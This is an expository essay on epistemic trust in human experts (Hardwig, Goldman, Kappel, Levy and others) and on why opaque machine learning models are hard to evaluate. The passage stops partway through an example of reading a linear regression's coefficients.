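# Trust in expert knowledge, and why the trustworthiness of complex machine learning models is hard to establish

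## Relying on experts for what we cannot check ourselves

Epistemic trust means believing something because a source one takes to be competent and honest says so, without having the source's evidence. Much of what people believe about medicine, physics or their own car's engine rests on it. In social epistemology, the part of the theory of knowledge that deals with what people learn from one another, philosophers ask when such beliefs are rational and whether they can amount to knowledge. The same questions now come up about machine learning models, computer programs that diagnose, forecast and answer questions by a process too complex for anyone to follow in full.

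A patient with an irregular heartbeat sees a doctor, who studies the trace from a heart monitor and tells her that she has premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart. She believes him, though she could not have read the trace herself. Even if he pointed to the odd beats, she would not know why they indicate this condition rather than a more serious one. He is an expert, someone with much more knowledge and skill in a domain than most people, and she is a novice, who cannot judge that domain by her own knowledge. On the standard analysis, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, and she has good reasons for believing it, and the patient's difficulty is with the third requirement.

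### Hardwig's argument

The diagnosis comes from the philosopher John Hardwig's list, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), of things he believes without having the evidence for them. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig's argument involves an expert A, a novice B and a claim p. A has evidence for p, meaning facts or arguments that help establish that p is true. B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig holds that this gives B a good reason to believe p, though an odd one, because B's reasons are about A and not p. The patient knows that her doctor trained for years and looked carefully at the trace. This gives her reason to think he knows what he is talking about, but it adds nothing to the medical case for the diagnosis. If each person in a chain relies on the next,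 the last one must have the evidence itself.

One could reasonably object that a competent doctor's word is evidence too, since competent doctors are mostly right. Hardwig anticipates this objection. He replies that B's reasons depend logically on A's however we use the word "evidence", and most of his later argument needs only that dependence.

B may be much worse off than someone who simply has not looked. Hardwig separates four ways in which B can lack what A has:

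1. B has not carried out the inquiry that would produce the evidence.
2. B is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps never could be.
3. B cannot assess the merits of the evidence that A's inquiry produced.
4. B may be unable even to understand that evidence or how it supports p.

More time would help someone who has merely not looked at the evidence, but it would not have helped Hardwig with relativity. He believes the theory although he never mastered first-year calculus and cannot read the books that support it. He still considers B's belief rational, even when all four conditions hold. He argues that in any complex culture, people together know far more than one person can learn. If only first-hand evidence made a belief rational, a very large share of everyone's beliefs would be irrational, and people would become less rational as collective knowledge grew.

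A conscientious patient might want to avoid depending on her doctor by reading up on cardiology and judging the doctor's reasons herself. Kant made thinking for oneself a maxim for avoiding error, and Hardwig finds the same ideal in most theories of knowledge, but he considers it romantic. A talented person could perhaps do without any given expert, but nobody can do without all of them, and anyone who tried would end up with crude, ill-informed and untested beliefs, which are less rational than beliefs taken from experts. If the patient (B) asks a second doctor (C) to vouch for the first doctor's (A's) reasons, she depends on two people instead of one. She may raise a good objection to the diagnosis, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether it is good.

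Hardwig allows a novice to refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a novice than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument and need not consider the motive. If the best experts disagree, the novice should suspend judgement or, if she must decide, admit that her basis for deciding is not rational. Deference can also go wrong through no fault of hers, since the expert may be a fraud or mistaken.

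The weak point in the argument is the phrase "good reasons" at the start of the formula. Hardwig himself says that a novice who cannot judge an expert's reasons cannot tell whether the person is an expert, beyond spotting the more obvious quacks. He answers that she can usually find someone better informed who will refer her onward, and that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than her own. But this only shifts the problem to deciding whom to ask. The philosopher Alvin Goldman later replied that trust need not be so blind, because novices do have evidence about experts.

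### Experts who depend on other experts

Scientists, like patients, rely on what they cannot check themselves more often than one might expect. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, submitted in 1983, on how readily a beam of high-energy photons produces charmed particles, short-lived particles containing a charm quark. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to him. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team divided into five regional groups to examine the photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events, and used computers to isolate 47 in which charm appeared. One group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data.

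No single person could have done this. Anyone who lived long enough to try would have wasted the effort, because Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years. Hardwig writes that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. A few of them wrote the draft, but he warns against assuming that those few completely understood the experiment and the analysis. All the authors were experimentalists, who could not make the changes in theory that their result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither experimentalists nor theorists could have designed and built the apparatus. Hardwig admits that the case is extreme, but of 42 papers on elementary particles that the same journal published over three months of 1983, only five had a single author.

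He reduces the pattern to a chain of five people. The letters now stand for colleagues:

- A knows m at first hand.
- B knows n at first hand.
- C knows that A knows m, and knows that m implies o.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and knows that n and o together imply p.
- E knows that D knows p.

In the charm experiment, m might be a fact about what the cameras can resolve, n a fact about how the software sorts events, and p the published result. D concludes that p without having the evidence for m or n. If there is no other way to reach p, and everyone who believes p has to rely on others for some of the steps, does anyone know p?

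If the answer is no, most scientific research never yields knowledge, because scientists work together. Hardwig finds this unattractive and offers two alternatives. One is that D and E know p "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. The other is that the group knows p but no member does, so D may say "we know" but never "I know". The second view preserves the old idea that a knower understands the claim and has the evidence for it, but it makes the knower a group rather than a person. Hardwig suspects that readers will find the second view easier to accept, but leaves the choice to them. The choice makes little practical difference to the patient, because on either view her belief is only as good as evidence that somebody else holds.

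Hardwig returned to the subject in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), whose argument Kappel reconstructs in *Believing on Trust* (2014). In Kappel's account, when a field has more evidence than one person can take in, either nobody knows its results, or people can know them while ignoring most of the best evidence, or only groups know them. Hardwig rejected the first two options, set groups aside for the sake of argument, and concluded that one person can know something because someone else knows it.

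The 1991 paper also sets out what a hearer assumes when taking an expert's word. The expert must be honest and say what she believes. She must be competent, meaning that she knows what would count as good reasons for the claim and is in a position to have them. She must also actually have good reasons when she thinks she does, which requires her to know her own limits. An honest and able doctor who fails to notice that a trace lies outside his field will still mislead his patient. Hardwig thought that researchers mostly could not verify all this about colleagues in other specialities. He did not think self-interest would keep scientists honest, because cheating is discovered too rarely and colleagues deal with each other too few times. He also doubted that the safeguards of research would catch the frauds, which left researchers to trust in the character of other scientists.

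### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People can rely on a person or thing without trusting it in this sense. They count on a chair to hold them up, for example, without assuming that it has an obligation to do so. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in an influential 1986 article. One of her examples is Kant, whose habits were reportedly so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. They relied on him, but as Dormandy (2020) observes in her *Introduction* to the volume *Trust in Epistemology*, they would have had no reason to feel betrayed if he had overslept.

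Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. For Baier, it is dependence on the other person's goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts her view with Katherine Hawley's, on which trust depends on commitment, whatever the person's motives. A worker who always brings too much lunch and lets a colleague finish it has promised nothing, so the colleague relies on the leftovers without trusting the worker to provide them. If the two have arranged to eat together, the worker owes the colleague an apology for not bringing lunch. The patient's attitude to her doctor counts as trust on both views. She counts on him to care about getting it right, or at least to do what a doctor undertakes to do, and she would feel betrayed if she learned that he had never looked at the trace.

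A chair fails both tests, and an instrument seems to fail them too. Karen Jones, who shares much of Baier's view, held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Miller and Freiman write in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* that philosophers commonly say a person who trusts a bridge really trusts those who designed, built and maintain it.

Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude toward a source, and trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make the source deserve it. Kappel counts a source as trustworthy in a domain if it is competent, meaning that it settles questions there with rather high reliability, and sincere, meaning that it honestly reports what it believes. Patients may trust a plausible quack who does not deserve it. Trustworthy people may also be disbelieved, as in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*,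 where Tom Robinson tells the truth to a jury too prejudiced to believe him. A novice therefore needs to trust the sources that deserve it, rather than simply to trust more.

Trustworthiness is also limited to particular tasks. A surgeon may deserve complete trust to operate but none to manage money. Kearns (2022) argues in *Contextual Trust* that conditions matter as well, and describes lending his car to a newly licensed friend who drove well in the suburbs but then went the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Hawley defines a trustworthy person as someone who avoids commitments she isn't competent to meet, which is close to Hardwig's requirement that experts know their own limits.

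### Whether trust can justify a belief

Leefmann and Lesle argue in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust* that even if novices cannot avoid trusting experts, it does not follow that trust turns their beliefs into knowledge. They object that Hardwig never explained how a novice's trust in a person could justify a belief about the world. People often trust someone for reasons that are not evidence for what that person says. A patient may accept her family doctor's word because finding out for herself would be tiring, or because doubt would make her anxious. The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold calls this coping trust. It can be sensible when the diagnosis is a bad cold and a mistake would do little harm, and reckless when the diagnosis is a rare autoimmune disease, but it has no bearing on whether either diagnosis is correct.

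Paul Faulkner's theory comes closer to meeting the demand. He argues that knowing someone depends on her can motivate a speaker to tell the truth, so trust helps produce the trustworthiness that justifies it. Leefmann and Lesle reply that this works only among people who already agree to trust the expert. A patient cannot answer a neighbour who doubts her doctor by citing her own trust. They propose basing the justification partly on the expert's visible standing as a good informant, which they consider no less important than the expert's knowledge and skill.

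They also object to the idea that novices should gather independent evidence about experts, because doing all that checking would take about as much work as becoming an expert. That seems too strong, since finding out whether a doctor holds a licence takes an afternoon at most.

Other critics of Hardwig hold that hearers usually have enough indirect evidence of this sort already. Boaz Miller's reply, as Miller and Freiman report it, starts from the fact that scientists sometimes announce discoveries on defective evidence. Suppose a researcher accepts a colleague's claim. His own evidence about the colleague is the same whether the colleague's data are sound or bad, yet he gains knowledge only if they are sound. Part of what justifies his belief must therefore lie outside his own mind. This is a good argument against the critics, but it shows only that the colleague's evidence matters, not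 that trust supplies any justification.

Kappel tries to say what trust does supply. He points out that if the novice really knew that the expert knew p, there would be no puzzle, because nobody can know a falsehood and the novice could simply infer that p is true. The hard case, and in his reading the normal one in collaborative research, is that she has too little evidence to know that the others did their part properly, though nothing suggests that they did not. Trust has to bridge that gap. Kappel takes it to be neither a belief about the source nor a feeling towards it, but a disposition to accept what the source says within some domain. A belief that comes from this disposition can be justified, or amount to knowledge, on three conditions:

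- The source is in fact trustworthy in that domain.
- The trust is discriminating, which means that it tends to pick out trustworthy sources.
- The trust is sensitive to defeaters: strong enough signs that the source is unreliable, or that the claim is false, would stop the person from believing it.

A patient who would believe anyone in a white coat does not meet the condition of discrimination, even if their doctor happens to be good. A patient who ignores news of their doctor's past mistakes is not sensitive to defeaters. If a skilled impostor deceives a careful patient but by luck gives the right diagnosis, the patient has a true belief but not knowledge.

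The account rests on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say why the process works. People use their memory without first proving it sound, and Kappel treats trust in a good source the same way. An opponent will say that a patient who is more confident than her evidence warrants either is irrational or has further evidence that nobody has mentioned. Kappel replies that justification does not always have to come from evidence. He does not defend reliabilism itself, so his reply will not persuade anyone who rejects it.

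On his account, the patient need not tell competent doctors from incompetent ones by herself. Medical schools and licensing boards can keep most incompetent people from practicing, so the doctors she believes are mostly good ones, whether or not she knows how the filtering works. But it also implies that if those institutions decayed without her noticing, her trust would no longer justify what she believed, even though it would feel the same to her.

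### A model in the expert's place

Now suppose that the diagnosis comes from a machine learning model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that are set by training rather than on rules written by hand. Its makers start with data, perhaps many thousands of heart traces that cardiologists have labelled with the right diagnosis. During training, the program computes an answer for a trace, compares it with the label, and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times across all the traces, and the makers then usually leave the parameters fixed. Given a new trace, the model uses those parameters in a long series of calculations to produce an output, such as a score of 0.9 for premature ventricular contractions. The language models behind chatbots work on the same principle, but they learn from text and output probabilities for the next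 fragment of text, which the system uses to build its answer piece by piece. Large models have billions of parameters, and nobody can follow how they all combined to give a particular answer. The patient receives what looks like an expert's verdict, but is no better able to check it than before. In Hardwig's formula, though, A was a person who had good reasons and who could be honest, competent and aware of the limits of that competence. Can a model take A's place, or can only the people who built and tested it do so?

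## How a non-expert can judge an expert

A novice has to decide whether to believe an expert, human or not. Philosophers have long studied this problem, mostly for human experts. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, framed the recent debate in reply to Hardwig, who had called a novice's trust in an expert blind.

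### Two experts who disagree

Suppose the patient with the irregular heartbeat asks for a second opinion, and another cardiologist tells her that the extra beats point to a dangerous condition. She cannot believe both doctors. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that people may accept what others tell them unless they have reason not to. That principle supports both doctors equally, so she needs evidence about the doctors themselves to choose between them.

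A fellow cardiologist could compare each doctor's opinions with her own, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. The patient has no opinions about heart traces that she would trust for this purpose. She is more like a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman asks whether novices can make similar checks on experts. A reputation for expertise is not proof of it, since a charlatan can have one too.

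He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have, without claiming that there are no others:

1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'.
2. Agreement from other experts with one side or the other.
3. Appraisals of the experts by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

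### Judging experts by their arguments

If the two cardiologists argue in front of her, the patient can listen for statements she can check. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside that field, and she may be able to check them. "These beats begin in the lower chambers" is esoteric for the patient, while "the monitor ran for only ten minutes" is exoteric, because she was wearing it. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the patient is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

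She will therefore seldom get what Goldman calls direct justification from an argument, which requires her to be justified in believing the premises and in thinking they support the conclusion. He thinks she may get indirect justification instead, by inferring from the way the experts argue which of them knows more. If her doctor answers every point the second cardiologist raises, and the cardiologist doesn't answer his, the best explanation may be that her doctor knows more. She can then infer that he is probably right without having followed his reasons.

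Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, as Goldman admits, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks that coaching undermines the whole method. A novice who cannot follow the content will not notice if an expert has learned to respond confidently even to objections he cannot answer. Grundmann, in a later survey also called *Experts*, gives arguing skill no substantial weight, because quacks may answer just as readily as experts. Correct answers would be a better sign, but a novice would need expertise to recognize them. These doubts seem right for a courtroom or a televised debate. A patient who asks a doctor her own questions is a little better off, because nobody has coached him for them.

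### Counting the experts who agree

The patient could ask more cardiologists and side with the majority. Goldman uses probability theory to work out when this helps. Let H be the claim that the extra beats are harmless, and let X and Y be two experts who both assert it. How far X's word should move the patient depends on a likelihood ratio:

P(X asserts H, given that H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, given that H is false)

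Suppose X would assert H with probability 0.8 if H were true and 0.2 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 4. When X asserts H, the patient multiplies her odds on H by this ratio, following Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. If her odds were 1 to 1, they become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

When she learns that Y agrees, she multiplies again, but by a ratio that allows for what she already knows about X:

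P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false)

Goldman's result follows from this second ratio. Its value depends on how Y came to agree, as these illustrative numbers show:

| How Y forms an opinion | Chance of agreeing with X if H is true | Chance of agreeing with X if H is false | Ratio | Probability of H after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, and as accurately as X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 94% |
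| Partly from X and partly by checking | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 86% |
| By following X some of the time, regardless of the truth | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 80% |
| By following X blindly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

If Y is independent of X, Y's agreement raises the odds that H is true to 16 to 1. Independence here is conditional, meaning that once we know whether H is true, X's answer doesn't help us predict Y's. A blind follower, like a guru's disciple, would have agreed with X whether or not H was true, so his agreement leaves the patient's confidence in H at 80%, and a thousand more disciples wouldn't change it. Goldman points out that this can happen even if Y doesn't always follow X. Y's agreement adds nothing whenever Y is as likely to agree with X if H is false as if H is true.

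A second expert, Y, can add weight to expert X's judgment by checking the matter without relying on X, for example by recording a new trace. Y can also start from X's reasons, look for objections X never considered, and find that those objections fail. Both methods add weight because they give Y a chance to catch any mistake X made.

A small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group who all follow one person. If three conditionally independent experts assert H, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, they multiply the odds of H by 64. If ten others deny H but all copy one equally reliable leader, they divide the odds by only 4, so even odds become 16 to 1 in favour of H. Goldman argues that a novice who knew how creationists and evolutionary scientists form their beliefs should not side with the creationists merely because there were more of them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested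 to him that novices could assume experts were independent until they had evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third person.

*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2006) rejects the principle that agreement without independence adds nothing. Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument for the principle depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He defends, with qualifications, siding with the larger number of experts. Goldman's algebra is correct for a follower whose loyalty has nothing to do with the leader's merits, but people often choose whom to follow. If Y picked X out of a dozen cardiologists because X's patients did well, Y's loyalty is some evidence that X is reliable. But once the patient has taken that into account, Y's agreement about one more trace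 adds nothing, so Goldman's warning still applies to each new claim.

Coady himself finds some truth behind the principle in economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide one after another and can see earlier choices. After a few matching choices, it becomes reasonable to ignore one's own evidence and go along, so a long run of agreement may rest on what the first few people knew. Barnett (2019), in *Belief dependence*, offers a test based on how far one should have expected the experts to agree before hearing them, with no mention of copying. If their agreement was certain in advance, twenty of them count for no more than one. By this test, two doctors who have never met might count for little more than one if they learned to read traces from the same textbook and apply it in the same way.

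Grundmann considers agreement among experts a better guide than any other sign, but he notes that relying on it is circular, because the patient must know who the experts are before she can count them. He proposes that she start by trusting science as an institution that, when it works properly, selects trained people, rewards criticism and keeps competition open. She should withdraw that trust if she learns that the institution has stopped working properly, as happened under Lysenkoism, the politically enforced doctrine that took over Soviet biology. Like Kappel's appeal to licensing boards, this makes her belief depend on how well the institution works.

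### Credentials

Goldman treats credentials and ratings as another form of agreement, because examiners pass trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic claims that they themselves hold. A patient can therefore learn from a certificate that her cardiologist is competent by the standards of cardiology, but not whether those standards are any good. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the real expertise of mental health professionals was much in doubt despite their credentials.

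Guerrero adds that the details of a credential matter and that novices usually cannot judge them. Sham institutions can issue impressive certificates, and a person with a real credential in one field may use it to claim authority in another. Professional bodies also find it hard to expel their own members. Even a well-earned credential mostly reflects past work. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Credentials still help the patient rule out people with no training, but her two cardiologists probably have similar ones.

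### Interests and biases

If only one of two disagreeing experts has a reason to lie, a novice with nothing else to go on should prefer the other. An expert's interests can also distort an honest opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues looked at economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses funded by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies.

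The gap does not prove that the funding changed anyone's conclusions, since companies may have chosen to pay for analyses of their more promising drugs. Either way, company-funded analyses so rarely reached an unfavourable conclusion that another without one should hardly change a reader's mind, while she would learn much more from an unfavourable one.

An expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out, but comparing two experts' interests helps only when those interests differ. Both experts may have something to gain, and a whole field may share a bias, perhaps because its members exaggerate their results to compete for funding. A shared bias also makes agreement within the field harder to interpret.

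Guerrero thinks philosophers have underestimated this problem. He studies what he calls strategic expertise contexts, in which a non-expert deals with an expert whose interests differ from hers enough to give her some reason for doubt. Doctors, lawyers, mechanics and politicians all work in such contexts much of the time. A doctor may, for example, want a patient to accept that a bad outcome was nobody's fault. Guerrero argues that an expert's bare word cannot justify belief here, because the novice could too easily have come to believe something false. She may need to answer four separate questions:

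- Is this person an expert in the domain?
- Is this person more of an expert than a rival?
- Does the expert believe that this is the truest thing she can say on the subject?
- Is this particular statement likely to be accurate?

Credentials mainly help show whether someone is an expert, and are hardly any help in judging her sincerity. To judge that, Guerrero would look at her record of integrity, such as whether she has faked data, misrepresented her opponents, avoided peer review or repeated claims after others refuted them. He thinks testimony can justify belief when the novice has good evidence of both integrity and past success, but ordinary people can rarely get both. Sometimes it is easier to change the expert's incentives. He recalls a story that the Chinese airline officials responsible for fixing the year-2000 computer bug were on a plane when the new year began. He notes that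 such arrangements avoid the problem of relying on an expert's word more than they solve it.

### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that whether a statement is esoteric, or beyond a novice's ability to check, depends on the hearer's place and time. This is his reply to the objection that a patient who cannot tell whether today's diagnosis is right seems no better able to judge last year's. In his example, an ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see.

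If someone repeatedly makes such predictions correctly, a novice can infer that she has some special knowledge or method, without knowing what it is. A novice can judge repairs in the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner may not know how to fix it, but she can see that it runs again after the technician's visit. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers. Goldman specifies that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones do, which matters in medicine because many patients get better on their own.

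Track records also support some of the other evidence, because once novices have used them to verify a few experts, they have reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend. Without such a starting point, novices would have to keep checking each expert by asking another, without end.

Many experts do not have a track record that a novice can use. Jurors cannot investigate the expert witnesses before them. Grundmann points out that history, philosophy and much of biology make few predictions that could form such a record, and that scientists often test their predictions in laboratories, where outsiders cannot interpret the results. Even a visible success may not show that the expert's diagnosis was right. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, observes that new brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the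 car needed them. Similarly, a patient may feel fine after her doctor treats her for a condition she never had.

### Whether the evidence helps when novices need it

Levy accepts that people use all five kinds of evidence and often gain knowledge by doing so, but he argues that this evidence can only extend trust they already have, not ground it. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust the professors they appoint, and someone who trusts a network of dissidents will trust the doctors it recommends. Both have checked credentials equally conscientiously. If one person's initial trust was better placed than the other's, more checking will not correct the difference.

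His main examples are long public disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which one side has learned to look like experts. It has fluent, well-credentialed debaters, and it accuses the other side of chasing grant money. When novices point to the scientific consensus, dissenters reply that it is groupthink. To assess that reply, a novice would have to know how much scientists in the field ought to depend on one another. All scientists depend on colleagues, as the charm experiment's 99 authors did, but the right amount varies from field to field. Levy compares novices who try to settle such questions with epistemic trespassers, experts who pass judgement in fields outside their own. He argues that novices can hardly expect to do better than these experts if trespassing makes even experts unreliable.

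In Goldman's terms, a sign that good and bad experts display equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's mind. The ratio moves towards 1 when bad experts imitate good ones. Disputes in which a sign clearly favours one side also tend to end early, so such signs are least useful in the disputes that remain. Levy similarly says that if a track record were easy to read, people would usually have used it already. These signs can still help a patient choosing between two cardiologists, neither of whom belongs to a campaign to deceive her, and Levy accepts that they filter out some unreliable testimony.

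Goldman and Levy still disagree about where a novice's trust can start. Goldman thinks that novices can verify a few experts for themselves, as with the eclipse, and extend their trust from there. Levy replies that in disputed cases people also dispute the experts' track records, so novices end up relying on other experts to tell them what those records are. He seems right about climate data, which few people can check, but not about eclipses. He proposes improving the signs novices use to judge experts, for example by helping more reliable news sources reach more people, much as trade associations once helped buyers deal with sellers they did not know.

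### Believing an expert and following advice

A patient who has decided which doctor to believe may still hesitate to follow his advice. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, distinguishes epistemic trust from recommendation trust, which means believing that one should do something because the trusted person says so. Bennett adapts a case of a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that has not spread. Her doctor recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, and warns that the last will cause months of great discomfort. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. She may accept everything the doctor says about the disease and still doubt that he has considered how much her work matters to her.

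For Bennett, a patient needs good reason to think that her doctor has good reason to believe his advice fits her values. The doctor need not share those values. Bennett tests this idea on criteria that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed for novices, which overlap with Goldman's. Evidence that an expert is dishonest or refuses to answer objections counts against advice as much as against factual claims. Credentials help less with advice, because an expert on cancer may know little about what a particular patient cares about. Agreement among experts can even reduce trust in their advice, because people who feel shut out by an educated elite may take it as a sign that the experts share one another's interests and not theirs.

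A patient may be able to close this gap more easily than the others, since she knows her values better than her doctor does and can tell him about them. She can't do this with public advice. Bennett describes someone who accepts what scientists say about a pandemic but suspects that an instruction to work from home suits office workers better than people in low-paid service jobs. Checking the scientists' credentials would not resolve that suspicion.

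Goldman's five sources differ both in what a novice can learn from them and in how they can mislead her:

| Source of evidence | What it can show a novice | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Which expert answers objections and which leaves them standing | Coaching and debating skill can imitate knowledge |
| Agreement | That several people who could have caught an error did not find one | Experts may copy one another or share a teacher, and the novice must first know who counts as an expert |
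| Appraisals and credentials | That other experts consider someone competent | The appraisers may be poor judges, and credentials may be out of date or from another field |
| Interests and biases | That one expert has more reason than another to mislead or to be mistaken | Both sides may have interests, or a whole field may share a bias |
| Track record | That someone has repeatedly been right about things the novice could check later | Many experts have no such record, and in public disputes people contest it |

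## Why a complex model is hard to check from the inside

Each of Goldman's five kinds of evidence has a counterpart when the diagnosis comes from a model. Instead of a doctor's arguments, the patient gets an explanation, which the model may produce itself or engineers may extract with a separate tool. She can check whether other models agree, though they may have learned from the same data. Evaluations by regulators or outside testers replace credentials and appraisals. Instead of an expert's interests, she has to consider what the model's training rewarded and what its developer gains if people use it. The model's track record consists of test results.

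A model seems open to inspection in a way that a doctor's brain is not, because its owner can print every parameter and every step of the calculation. If an engineer could check those steps as an accountant checks a ledger, the patient would need much less other evidence to trust the model.

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have a practical reason to want to check a model from the inside. Of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second, their software keeps only about 100. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes a group there that was considering deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of calculation, to sort the collisions faster. Nobody would then be able to reconstruct why the software had kept one collision and discarded another, and some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare". They also couldn't build up a track record of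 its decisions to discard collisions, because those data would be gone.

### What makes a process opaque

Most later writers start from the definition of epistemic opacity in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Humphreys was writing about simulations, which are programs that calculate step by step how something like the weather will develop. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. A proof that is opaque to a first-year student may therefore be clear to her by her third year. Which steps are relevant can also vary from person to person, since one mathematician may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

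Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements of the process. The heart trace is opaque to the patient, but probably not essentially so, because people much like her become cardiologists.

Perhaps none of the 99 authors in Hardwig's example understood the whole charm experiment, but the team could divide the understanding among its members. Humphreys considers this parallel and thinks computation is different, because no person or group can in practice examine and justify every step behind a simulation's output. Hardwig's chain of trust ended with people who had the evidence themselves. If part of the chain is a computation that nobody can examine in full, even the specialists are in something like the novice's position. People then have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a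 problem Humphreys calls the anthropocentric predicament.

He attributes the difficulty partly to the speed of computers. Creel replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, yet anyone can examine it afterwards. Length is a more serious obstacle, since checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime. Even someone who finished might not understand how the steps worked together. An engineer who had confirmed every multiplication in the heart model would know that the arithmetic was right, but not why the model gave this trace a score of 0.9.

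The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has proposed a more practical standard, that a person be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Creel objects that being able to trace one prediction easily tells us little about the rest of the model. For example, an input that immediately produces an error message is easy to trace, but tracing it does not make the whole program transparent.

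These accounts mostly attribute the difficulty of checking a model to the limits of the person checking it. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from those limits. If he is right, even a cleverer or more patient person might not be able to overcome it.

### Kinds of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, distinguished three causes of opacity in machine learning models. Companies and governments may keep a model secret. People affected by it may lack the skill to read code. The third cause is scale. Training adjusts a huge number of quantities together to reduce error, and nothing guarantees that the result will suit human ways of reasoning. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A law could force a company to open its model to inspectors, and a patient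 could hire a specialist to read the code, but neither would solve the problem of scale, which the developer's own engineers also face.

Creel asks what a skilled person with full access would still need to know. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure by which a program turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
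- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

She argues that a person can have any of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, knew what their software was supposed to calculate but discovered errors in the code only when they compared the results of two standard packages. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can corrupt the stored data, and reading the program would not reveal that this had happened on a given flight.

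Neural networks usually lack functional transparency. Creel distinguishes two algorithms, the one that trains the network and the one that training produces. An engineer may have written the first and have a complete record of every run, yet be unable to describe the second except by listing all its calculations.

The philosopher Florian Boge makes a related distinction between not knowing how a network changed in response to its data and not knowing what it learned from them. He argues that reducing one kind of ignorance does not necessarily reduce the other. We might follow every adjustment during the heart model's training and still not know which features of a trace it uses.

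Boge also explains why ordinary simulations are less obscure in this respect. Scientists who write an equation for a weight on a spring include a symbol for friction, and they know what the symbol means before they run the simulation. If they use the same equation for the concentration of a chemical, they give the symbol a new meaning. The designers of a deep network normally interpret only its inputs and outputs. Training sets the numbers in between, and usually nobody assigns them a meaning.

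On how networks learn, *The Opacity of Descent* (2026) defends the strong claim that researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution training will find, and that they understand the features a network has learned only after training. Boge's other question, about what the network has learned, is easier to understand with some numbers.

### Reading the numbers in a model

A linear regression multiplies each input by a number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Here is one with invented coefficients that estimates systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two figures in a reading:

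blood pressure = 80 + 0.5 × age + 0.8 × body mass index + 2 × grams of salt per day

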